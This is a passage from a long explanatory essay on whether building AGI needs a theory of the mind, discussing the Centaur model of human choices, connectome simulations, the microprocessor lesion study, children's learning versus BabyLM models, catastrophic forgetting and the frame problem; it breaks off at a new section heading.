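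For each experiment, the team trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Their score was the −log p used to train language models, averaged over the choices people made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which is what a model would get if it always gave the person's choice a probability of 64%. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment scored 0.56, equivalent to 57%, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Where the team had a specialised model to compare, Centaur beat it in all but one experiment. The comparison may have favoured Centaur a little. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from earlier in the session (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024, *Centaur*, preprint).

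Three further tests used experiments that were not in Centaur's training data. One kept the structure of a familiar experiment but changed its story, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another used a three-option version of a game that appeared in the training data only with two options or with more than three. The last used logical reasoning problems, a subject the team had excluded from Psych-101.

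| Test (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur also did well when it played by itself, using its own earlier choices as the record. In one slot-machine game, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with similar statistics with only 35%. People in the original study were also better at predicting other people than the artificial player.

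### Did Centaur learn the tasks or a shortcut?

Some people in an experiment tend to repeat their earlier choices and others tend to alternate, so a model can use these habits to predict their choices while ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task from the transcripts and found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models. When they kept the task and removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks.

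In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) went further and gave Centaur a false instruction. The instruction was to output the letter J whenever the marker for a choice appeared, whatever came before or after it. News reports described this inaccurately as "Please choose option A." On the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best, it did not follow the instruction and kept predicting people's real choices, beating the specialised models on all four. It also beat them on all four when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the list of choices. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Yet it did significantly better with the full, correct transcript than in any of these conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed or changed.

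The false instruction is weaker evidence than it sounds. The transcripts below it still showed a real participant pressing J on some trials and other keys on others. Anyone asked to predict her next choice would soon conclude that she was ignoring the instruction, and would disregard it when predicting. The test shows that Centaur does not follow instructions as a chatbot should, but nobody had trained it to. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers did not answer questions about the test before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in either study, told the magazine that four tasks could not refute the wider programme but had shifted the burden of proof.

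A broader test partly offsets the earlier result. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the transcript missing. On a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is performance with the complete transcript, the models scored 0.84 without instructions. They fell to −0.12, worse than guessing, when the sentences kept their form but lost their content, so that "50 points" became "some points". With only the earlier choices, they fell to −0.26. Choice histories had been enough on Xie and Zhu's tasks, but they were not enough on average here. Some of the fall may have come from the altered text being unlike anything in the training data. Still, the models clearly depended on what participants saw and on the results of their choices.

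When Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials, the models' predictions barely changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. The predictions changed a lot in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer, so the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds of task.

The models did much worse on new experiments. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models predicted people's behavior better than the best ordinary language model with no training on psychology data. Larger models did better on these experiments, though size hardly mattered on familiar ones. Much of what a small model learns from Psych-101 seems to be specific to the experiments in it.

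### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur predicted people's choices perfectly, it would not explain them. A harbourmaster who predicts the tides from old records can't work out how dredging the channel will change them unless he knows what moves the water. Similarly, a theory of the mind should show why people choose as they do and what would happen if something in them were different.

A theory is valuable partly because of what it rules out. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that no serious theory of memory allows for people remembering long lists better than short ones, or for memories becoming easier to recall the longer they go unused. ACT-R's formula makes the second impossible because every term shrinks with time. Centaur could be trained on invented data with either pattern, and it would probably fit them. Even Centaur's small set of added parameters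 comes to about ten for every choice in Psych-101. The critics have a stake in the comparison, since they include Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, but their argument holds regardless.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nothing in Centaur corresponds to the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can produce very implausible behaviour. They also doubt that the tests were severe enough. A model can perform very well on average over millions of choices and still fail on the few that matter. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend comparing models on the conditions that experimenters designed to separate rival theories. In the experiment on rotated objects that Marr described, for example, a model could predict most of the answers correctly without showing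 the steady rise in decision time.

Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In an experiment on choosing between two products, people saw ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people take the product with more positive ratings and go by the best expert only if there is a tie. The team wrote this rule as a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule had missed some of the pattern in the choices. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had taken the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a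 weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the best expert, and the new formula scored 71.7.

The mixture is a small explanation that a person can read and test, and Centaur helped researchers find it by showing where to look. Oh and Gobet recommend using good predictors in the same way, to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable and therefore how much a theory has yet to explain. It is not yet known how often this works for anything more complex than choosing between two products.

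Making a system more useful can also make it a poorer model of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a larger collection, found that the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant makes it worse at matching human behaviour, and that this effect is stronger in newer models. This is a difficulty for the view that an AGI has to resemble the human mind.

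### Wiring diagrams

Other researchers skip behaviour and map every neuron and connection in the brain, producing a connectome. Findings from the worm *C. elegans*, which has the smallest nervous system mapped this way so far, support Paul Allen's doubt that a scan alone would be of much use. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded which others responded. The signals did not travel as models based on the wiring predicted. This was partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to, and a wiring diagram does not show these routes.

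Simulations of the worm fill such gaps by fitting the model to data. A 2024 simulation from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, together with a soft body in simulated fluid, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food. The wiring alone did not produce this movement, because the team had adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated neurons' activity resembled recordings from real ones. Worms also do more than move towards food, since they learn, mate and change their behaviour when starved.

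In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections between them. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation with very simple neurons. Each adds its inputs to a total that gradually leaks away, fires when the total passes a threshold, and either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. All of them share the same basic settings. When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding. The wiring evidently explains much of what happens along a short path from taste to movement. But the simulation left out hormone-like signals, direct electrical links between cells, all learning, and the fly's internal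 state, such as hunger, which changes how a fly responds to sugar even though its wiring stays much the same.

The mouse is far harder. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections, along with recordings of roughly 75,000 of the neurons made while the mouse watched videos. Together, the map and recordings let researchers confirm that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other. A companion study trained a network on recorded activity, and it predicted neurons' responses to new videos well. The network was not derived from the wiring, however, so it predicts the cortex's activity in roughly the way Centaur predicts human choices. The cubic millimetre is a small part of a mouse's brain, which has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Many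 of the mapped connections also run off the edge of the map to cells that nobody traced.

If someone simulated a whole human brain accurately, they would have built a mind without having a theory of how it works. They would still have a big advantage, because they could stop the simulation, change one connection and run it again. Two researchers have tested whether experiments like these are enough to explain a simpler system.

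### The microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They took the MOS 6502, the chip design behind several early home computers and the Atari games console, and used a simulation that reproduced all of its 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, at every level from the voltages to the instructions. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it as if nobody did, to find out whether the methods would recover the answer. As behaviours they used three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!*

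Neuroscientists learn a lot by observing which abilities an animal or a patient loses when part of the brain is damaged. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games would still start. About 1,560 of the transistors made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some of the rest stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* aren't specific to that game. They belong to circuits that do simple operations, such as adding two binary digits and a carry, and the game happens to need a certain circuit at a moment when the others don't. The reasoning that neuroscientists often use would wrongly identify these as the transistors that produce *Donkey Kong*.

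The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more often when the screen reached a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular kinds of image, but the transistors were not computing brightness. Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip showed rhythms like those found in brains. One technique for finding patterns across all the transistors at once did pick out the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out one by one, which is basic to how it works. More data could not have helped much, since Jonas and Kording already had a complete and perfectly accurate record of every transistor.

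The comparison is too harsh on neuroscience because chips and brains differ. Evolution and learning give brains more specialisation and spare capacity than engineers give a processor, and neurologists have learned something true from stroke patients who lose the ability to recognise faces. Three games also cover a very small range of behaviour. If the chip had run a hundred programs, including some that only add, the lesions might have led a patient observer to the adder, but only if the observer already had the idea that the chip might contain one. Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists try their methods on systems like this, where they can check the answer, before trusting those methods on brains.

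## How do people learn from so little, and keep learning?

Nobody can fully explain how people learn so much from so little experience, or how they keep learning without losing what they already know. A child who plays *Donkey Kong* improves within minutes and can still ride a bicycle afterwards, whereas the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied runs the game the same way every time. Current AI systems are weak at both learning from little experience and retaining what they know, which makes learning one of the better cases for the claim that AGI must wait for a theory of the mind.

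### The size of the gap

The psychologist Michael Frank published estimates of how many words people take in by each age, in the code for a chart (mcfrank, 2024, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*). His lower bound is 100,000 words a month. His upper bound is a million a month, plus 250,000 a week after the age of five, presumably for reading. By age ten, the total is between 12 million and 185 million words.

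Many AI developers no longer disclose how much text they train on, but *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, reports about 12.5 trillion tokens. A token is usually a little shorter than an English word, but this model's tokens hold more text than most, so counting each one as a word makes little difference.

Driving allows a similar comparison. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says its writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence in Florida. That is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads.

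| Comparison | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, highest estimate for the child | 185 million words | 12.5 trillion tokens | 68,000 |
| Language, lowest estimate for the child | 12 million words | 12.5 trillion tokens | 1,040,000 |
| Driving, real roads only | 1,500 miles | 200 million miles | 130,000 |

Waymo's system has also driven billions of simulated miles, and counting those would push the driving ratio above a million. For language, Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, or a factor of between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand.

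These ratios overstate the difference in learning ability. Motif 3's training text covers advanced mathematics, programming and Korean, which most ten-year-olds have not learned. Waymo's cars drove many of their miles after they could drive well, and a new driver with 50 hours of practice is still unusually likely to crash. The new driver has also spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and riding as a passenger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that by the age of four a child's brain has received at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children who are born blind still learn to talk well, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

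### Innate structure

Every learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Suppose a child hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" She might conclude that speakers form a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the main clause's "is". Both rules fit this example, but only the second works for "The dog that is barking is hungry". The first would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" When Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind in the 1980s, the children made plenty of mistakes, but not that one.

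Noam Chomsky's explanation is that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be, which he called Universal Grammar. The argument for this, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus, is that the speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on grammars with the same complex rules (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*).

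Children learn grammar from limited evidence, so they must have some bias, but that bias need not be specific to language. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave an idealised Bayesian learner a sample of speech to children and a choice of grammars. It preferred grammars that build sentences from phrases within phrases, although it was not set up to favour them. Such a learner would move the correct "is" when turning a statement that contains two into a question. But the researchers supplied the candidate grammars, whereas a child has to come up with her own. Universal Grammar would also not explain how people quickly learn skills other than language, such as driving.

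### Models of causes

Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which is that people learn quickly because they work out what produced the things they see. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter can imagine the pen strokes that made it, so she can recognise it in another person's handwriting after a single example. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among twenty. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, a program that inferred strokes 3.3%, and a standard deep network 13.5%.

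The program's designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. It therefore shows how useful a causal model is once a learner knows what kind of cause to look for. It does not explain how a child discovers that letters come from pens or that illness comes from germs.

Lake and his colleagues also pointed to Atari games, which a DeepMind program practised for about 924 hours each, while the people it was compared with practised for about two. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which learned a model of each game and planned with it, beat the human scores on a typical game after two hours of play. This supports Lake's view that learning a model of the world reduces the experience needed. It is a problem for the building argument, because the developers closed this gap without an explanation of how people learn games. But the games are much simpler than driving, and the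 program learned each one separately.

### Exploring and being taught

Passive learners waste much of their experience. Suppose one of 64 switches works a light, and a girl can turn on any group of switches at once. If she tries half the remaining switches each time, she will find the right one in six tries. Someone who can only watch a stranger try the switches one by one in random order will wait about 32 tries on average.

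The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared children to scientists who learn by experiment (her latest essay on the subject is *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, 2026). In a 2014 study by Gopnik, Christopher Lucas and others, preschool children and adults watched a machine that played music when certain blocks were on it. Children were better than adults at working out that the machine sometimes needed two blocks together. The adults tended to assume that one block was enough, probably because most devices they knew worked that way.

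Children also learn from how people teach them. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately demonstrated one of them, the children explored the toy less than children who had seen her discover it by accident. They seem to have inferred from one demonstration that the toy probably did nothing else, since a teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding.

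Technology Networks reports on a framework by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that combines these ideas. In this framework, children have an advantage over text-trained AI because their learning is active, social and multisensory. How much teaching matters is uncertain. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane children, who live in a forager-farmer society and hear very little speech directed at them. They also cite evidence that English-speaking children learn more from such speech than from what they overhear.

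### Evolution as earlier training

A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth. Human babies inherit less obvious abilities. Transformer notes that newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. Perhaps people learn quickly because natural selection did most of the training before they were born, and childhood is only the last stage of that training.

The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can carry at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has one bit for every 16,000 of them. The language model behind Centaur has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, which take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the genome. Only part of the genome's capacity is available for the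 brain, because genes also have to build the rest of the body, and much of the genome has no known function.

Evolution therefore can't have given children the equivalent of a trained network's weights. But it could have given them rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect, what a baby attends to and finds rewarding, and how her synapses change with experience. A knitting pattern can specify a hundred thousand stitches on one page because the stitches repeat, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that the genome must compress the brain's wiring in a similar way.

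A short result can still take a long search to find. A safe's combination may have only six digits, yet a thief may need up to a million tries to find it. Similarly, evolution may have taken an enormous number of lives to find a good learning procedure that takes up very little of the genome. If so, engineers might also find one by trial and error, without understanding why it works. But they could not make as many tries as evolution did, so a theory of how people learn could still save them a great deal of time.

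### BabyLM

Researchers can test some of these ideas by training a model on about as many words as a child encounters, as the BabyLM challenge has done every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. Entrants may choose their own training text, up to 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. They may repeat the text during training, up to a total of 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict. A new track combines English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may use a larger model to write text or score answers, but they may not train their own model to copy its internal probabilities.

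The most common test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues found that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time, and the majority verdict of a group agrees 96% of the time. Children reach adult-like grammar at about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

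Models do worse on the constructions used in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, the problem the children with the barking dog had solved, and training on 50 million words did not help. Some researchers have claimed that large language models refute Chomsky because they learn grammar without an innate one. Bazin and colleagues reply that these models need inhuman amounts of data, so they don't show that a child could learn grammar that way. The small models' failures don't show that Chomsky is right either, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed.

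Progress has been slow on other tests too. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained for comparison. The best new entry averaged 58.4 across the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the old design. Some small models did about as well on the grammar test BLiMP as one with 70 billion parameters, which suggests that much of grammar can be learned from little data. Models trained on 100 million words still fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

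Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their model led the 2026 Strict-Small track on 8 September, with an overall score of 42.25. An automated research system at Zhejiang University planned and ran the experiments that produced the model. The overall score averages nine very different measures, so the separate results are more informative. The top models scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. On a test of tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes, they scored between 17 and 29. Each question in the 2025 version of that test had five possible answers, so guessing would give 20.

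The challenge has also produced some evidence against explanations based on the senses and on teaching. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and that none trained with a teacher beat the best text-only entries. This evidence is weak because there were few entries and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects. More tellingly, Bazin and colleagues found that models learned about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from transcripts of conversations with children. Adults talk to children in a very different style from Wikipedia's, so either the difference matters less to children than people think, or children get something from conversation that these models cannot use.

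Winning entries do not always learn as a child would. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that led the multilingual track when it was submitted and beat the baseline by 11 points, partly because a large language model summarised and translated its training text. A child has no help from a system that has already read trillions of words. Most models also read their text several times, whereas a child hears each remark once, though she may remember it.

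### Catastrophic forgetting

BabyLM measures learning over a single course of training, but people have to learn one thing after another. Neural networks trained on one task after another tend to lose what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

For example, suppose a model predicts café bills by adding two weights, one for soup and one for bread. Both start at zero. Its first task is to learn that soup and bread together cost £6. Training raises both weights to 3, since each contributes equally to the error. Its second task is to learn that soup alone costs £4. Training raises the soup weight to 4 but leaves the bread weight at 3, because there is no bread on the bill. The model now predicts £7 for soup and bread, so it has forgotten the first task.

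The model could have learned both bills, since weights of 4 and 2 give the right answer for each. Training that alternates between the bills reaches those weights. But training on the second bill alone corrects only the second error, and nothing protects the earlier answer. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a network that had learned to add one to other digits. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the sums it had known. Children sometimes confuse new sums with old ones, but they do not forget all the old ones.

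Developers of large models avoid the problem by training on all the material mixed together, which amounts to alternating the bills. This works well, but the problem returns when they want to add something later.

### Learning at two speeds

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, records individual events quickly. It uses a different small set of neurons for each event, so a new memory overwrites little. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and stores overlapping patterns, which let it pick up what many events have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which gradually learns them alongside older material. In the café, this would mean keeping the old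 bill and reviewing it while learning the new one.

The theory, known as complementary learning systems, explains the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remembered much of his earlier life. He also got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before. Recordings from rats support the idea of replay, because cells in the hippocampus that fire in sequence while a rat runs along a track often fire in the same order when it sleeps.

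But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks training rats to remember where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food. The rats then learned where to find two new flavours in a single trial. Two days later, the team destroyed the rats' hippocampi, and the rats still remembered the new locations. The cortex seems to store new facts quickly if they fit what it already holds. McClelland has since revised the theory to allow for this, but it is unclear how the brain recognises that something fits, or how it chooses what to replay.

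### How brains store memories

Neuroscientists also disagree about what physically changes when someone learns. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, about 70% agreed that memories depend on which neurons connect to each other and how strongly, but there was no consensus on which physical details matter.

In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory taught mice to fear a box and gave them a drug that stopped the synapses between the relevant neurons from strengthening. The mice later showed little fear of the box, but when the team switched on the same neurons with light, the mice froze. The memory had apparently survived without the stronger synapses, perhaps in the pattern of connections, but the mice had lost the ability to retrieve it. A minority of researchers think that some memories are stored inside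 neurons, in their molecules. Another puzzle is how memories can last for decades when the proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks. Something must keep rebuilding the same arrangement.

Engineers don't need to settle any of this to build a machine that remembers. Computers already store facts far more reliably than brains do, but they lack the ability to use new experience to improve what they know and can do without damaging the rest. The idea that the brain replays old memories is more relevant to this problem than the chemistry of synapses.

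### Learning with frozen weights

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. Motif 3's training text ends in March 2026, so the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. This inability to keep learning is a weakness by most definitions of AGI, and *A Definition of AGI* scores long-term memory storage separately.

A model with frozen weights can still learn temporarily from its context window, the text it is currently working with. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." Earlier models did worse than chance at matching "holds" to "man" rather than to "keys". Andrew Lampinen then gave a newer model with 7 billion parameters two example sentences before the test, and it did at least as well as people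 without any change to its weights. Its larger size may explain part of the improvement, but more examples improved its results further.

Models acquire this seemingly humanlike ability to learn from two examples through a great deal of earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues found that it does not develop reliably in BabyLM models. They cite work suggesting that the necessary mechanism appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least thirteen times the highest estimate of what a ten-year-old has heard. Like evolution in the account above, large-scale training is a long process that produces a fast learner. Comparing total training data therefore does not show how quickly the trained model can learn some new tasks.

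The context window is limited in size, and its contents are lost when a session ends. Developers work around this with external memory, which lets a system save notes or documents and search them later. This works well for facts. A nurse who had to relearn her ward from her own notes each morning could still find every patient's allergies. But she would probably be worse at spotting a patient who is about to deteriorate, because experienced nurses often can't put what they notice into words. A system with external memory likewise can't look up anything it didn't write down, and it also has to identify which note it needs.

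### Updating the weights

Other methods change the weights and try to limit the damage to what the model already knows. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then learn from them. When tested without the passage, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training with its notes. As it studied more passages, however, it gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

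Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. To measure forgetting, they taught the model new facts and then tested it on a different set of questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, by 71% when they trained a small set of added parameters, and by only 11% with their own method. The model learned as many of the new facts with all three methods. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus also keeps new memories apart so that they interfere less.

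In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They gave a model a worked example in its context window, then trained the same model to answer the same way without the example. Because the model is trained on its own answers, training changes its existing behaviour less. It learned new skills better than with ordinary training on examples and forgot much less. A single model also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

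Yang and colleagues used a related precaution for their BabyLM entry. While training the model to make more use of distant context, they also trained it to keep its existing predictions on ordinary text. Both of their runs beat ordinary continued training from the same starting model, and the overall score rose slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25. Their tests also revealed a problem in how researchers measure forgetting. In some controlled tasks, a model recovered its old performance on familiar items but could not apply the same skill to new names, so testing only the old items would have missed the loss.

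Another option is to leave existing networks alone and add new ones. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose groups of small specialist models, where an organisation can replace one without retraining the others. An update to the legal model then can't damage the medical one, but it can't improve it either, whereas a person who learns some law may become a better doctor.

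So far, researchers have tested methods that update weights only on a few skills learned in sequence or on thousands of facts. A nurse learns on almost every shift for thirty years, and much of what she learns changes how she understands things she learned long before. If a method's score fell by 11% with each batch of new facts, less than a third of it would be left after ten batches. Nobody yet knows whether the better methods would keep working over thirty years of updates, and the theory of complementary learning systems is too general to predict it.

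## How do people judge what is relevant and think of new ideas?

When a patient's breathing changes, an experienced nurse thinks of the two or three things that matter out of the hundreds of thousands she knows. Nobody can explain in detail how she finds them. Nobody can fully explain where new ideas come from either. The two puzzles are related, because a new idea is often an old piece of knowledge that nobody had thought relevant. Some philosophers and linguists have concluded that no current theory of the mind can explain these abilities, and a few people think machines cannot have them. Results from 2026 are directly relevant to the claim about machines.

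### One changed fact

Suppose a woman hears that her sister has broken a wrist. She realises at once that her sister can't drive the children to school on Thursday, and a little later that Saturday's tennis is off. She doesn't consider whether her sister's birthday has moved or whether Lima is still the capital of Peru. If she held 100,000 beliefs and checked each one against the news, she would need about 83 minutes at 50 milliseconds per check, the time that the cognitive architecture ACT-R allows for a step of thought. She would still miss consequences that follow only from two beliefs together. For example, the injury affects the dog because the dog has to see the vet on Friday and only the sister has a car. Checking every pair of beliefs at the same rate would take nearly eight years.

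Philosophers call this the frame problem: how does a reasoner work out what a change affects without going through everything it leaves alone? The name comes from a narrower problem in AI. In the 1960s, researchers who described the world to computers in logic found that they also had to state what each action did not do. If they wrote only that painting a door makes it red, the computer could not infer that a shut door was still shut afterwards. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, they might need almost 100,000 sentences about things that stay the same. A general rule removes the need for most of them. For every fact f and action a:

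f holds after a if a makes f true, or if f held before a and a does not make f false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, AI researchers have more or less solved this technical version. But the rule works only when someone has already listed what each action changes, and nobody has such a list for broken wrists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary robot that had to rescue its battery from a room with a ticking bomb. Its designers had told it to ignore irrelevant implications, so it sat outside the room listing thousands of implications to ignore, and the bomb went off while it was still adding to the list.

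### Fodor on general reasoning

Jerry Fodor thought the frame problem marked the limit of what cognitive science could explain. According to Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Fodor believed that computational theories work well only for input systems, such as vision and the early stages of understanding speech. These systems are modules, which use a limited kind of information and ignore most of what the person knows. For example, two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A psychologist can therefore explain the illusion without considering the person's other beliefs.

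General reasoning, which Fodor called central cognition, has no such boundary. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which seemed too short a time for natural selection to have produced today's species. Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity in uranium salts the year before, and within about a decade geologists could use it to date rocks, which turned out to be far older than Kelvin's estimate. No biologist would have thought to study uranium salts to learn about the origin of species, yet a fact about them had become evidence on that question.

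Fodor concluded that any belief may bear on any other, and that the support for a hypothesis depends on everything else a person believes. This is a problem for computational theories, which explain thinking as a series of steps that each work on a few symbols. For example, whether a hypothesis is the simplest one available depends on the whole body of beliefs, so a step that works on only a few symbols cannot determine it. Processing every belief at each step would take too long, and processing only a selection might leave out a relevant one. Always making the right selection would require judging what is relevant, which is the ability the theory is supposed to explain. Fodor jokingly proposed a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", that the more global a mental process is, meaning the more it depends on the whole body of beliefs, the less anybody understands it. He thought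 it unlikely that anyone would ever understand such processes.

However, people do not always notice which of the things they know are relevant. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue it passed through. The answer is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About a tenth of students found it without help. Other students first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending it along several roads. Only about three in ten solved the problem, but about three-quarters did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many of the students therefore had the knowledge they needed but did not see that it was relevant. A theory of human thought only has to describe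 a quick method that often works, which should be easier to find than the perfect one that Fodor's argument rules out.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed relevance theory, in which information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes to process. This suggests when to stop thinking, which Fodor had called "Hamlet's problem". People could follow the easiest lines of thought first and stop when further thought no longer seems worth the effort. That fits the woman's case, since the school run probably came to mind before the vet because she thinks about it every day. But *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) also raises the obvious difficulty of how a mind can have sensible expectations of relevance before it knows what is relevant. In ACT-R, this is handled by having facts used often and recently come to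 mind first. This works for the school run, but a biologist in 1897 who relied on it would have taken a very long time to think of uranium.

### Chomsky on ordinary speech

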